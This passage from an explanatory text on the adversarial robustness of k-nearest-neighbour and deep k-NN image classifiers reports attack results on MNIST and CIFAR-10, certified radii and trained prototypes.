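In their experiments, sensitivity predicted robustness better than intrinsic dimension did. Features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, had the highest dimension they measured, 14.5, but a sensitivity of only 1.5. Fooling k-NN on these features took an average perturbation of 3.07, more than for the features of any other network without adversarial training. Features from a network trained to separate the classes into tight clusters had a dimension of only 7.0 but a sensitivity of 38, and an average perturbation of 1.71 was enough to fool k-NN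 on them.

Their results on CIFAR-10 also looked promising. An adversarially trained network was 80.5% accurate on its own, and the attack needed an average Euclidean perturbation of 1.24 to fool it. Using k-NN on the network's features lowered accuracy to 79.5% but raised the average perturbation to 2.30. For an ordinary network, k-NN reduced robustness, lowering the average perturbation from 0.21 to 0.14.

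*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) introduced the attack on k-NN used in these tests, and used it to fool Papernot and McDaniel's classifier. The attack replaces the vote with a smooth function so that it can follow gradients through the network. A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner improved it by updating the list of relevant neighbours as the attack changes the image and by starting from several images. The averages below are for the first 100 correctly classified MNIST test images.

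| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Perturbation, 2019 attack | Perturbation, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| k-NN on one layer, ordinary network | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| k-NN on one layer, adversarially trained network | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Deep k-NN, ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep k-NN, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |

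Under a standard attack, the adversarially trained network without k-NN needed an average perturbation of 2.83, more than any classifier in the table under the 2020 attack. The apparent advantage of k-NN had come from a weak attack. k-NN did still improve accuracy on unperturbed digits, where the network alone got 96.5% right. Sitawarin and Wagner didn't repeat the CIFAR-10 test, so the 2.30 there is probably too high.

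Even the newer attack fails to find the smallest perturbations. For 1-NN on the digits 3 and 5, the perturbations it found had an average size of 2.75, while the true minimum average was 2.48.

Deep k-NN may be more useful for rejecting suspicious inputs. An average perturbation of 1.75 changed its prediction, but the new predictions had little support among the neighbours. Making all the neighbours agree on the wrong label took a perturbation of 4.03, which people can clearly see. Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack might need a smaller one.

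One can also build the network so that L is at most 1, which makes the certificate valid for pixels again. Sitawarin and Wagner did this with an autoencoder for MNIST and ran 1-NN on different layers. On the pixels themselves, 1-NN was 96.8% accurate, and the certificate guaranteed an average radius of 0.96. On the first layer the figures were 97.0% and 0.86, and on the narrowest layer 97.5% and 0.39. Using the narrowest layer instead of the pixels raised accuracy by less than one percentage point and reduced the average guaranteed radius by more than half. The radius fell because such a network can still shrink distances, and the gap between a and b shrank from layer to layer.

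### Trained prototypes

Another remedy keeps the distance simple and changes the stored points. A training algorithm can place each prototype wherever that increases the certified radius, even if the prototype resembles no training image. On MNIST, Voráček and Hein's 4,000 prototypes had an average certified radius of 1.96, compared with the exact average of 1.49 that Wang, Liu and colleagues found for 1-NN on the full training set. The comparison is rough because the test images differed, but it suggests that a much smaller set of well-placed points can be more robust than the full training set.

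This works for digits because Euclidean distance between pixels is a fairly good guide to which digit an image shows. For photographs, pixel distance is a poor guide no matter where the prototypes are placed, so trained prototypes also need a feature distance such as LPIPS.
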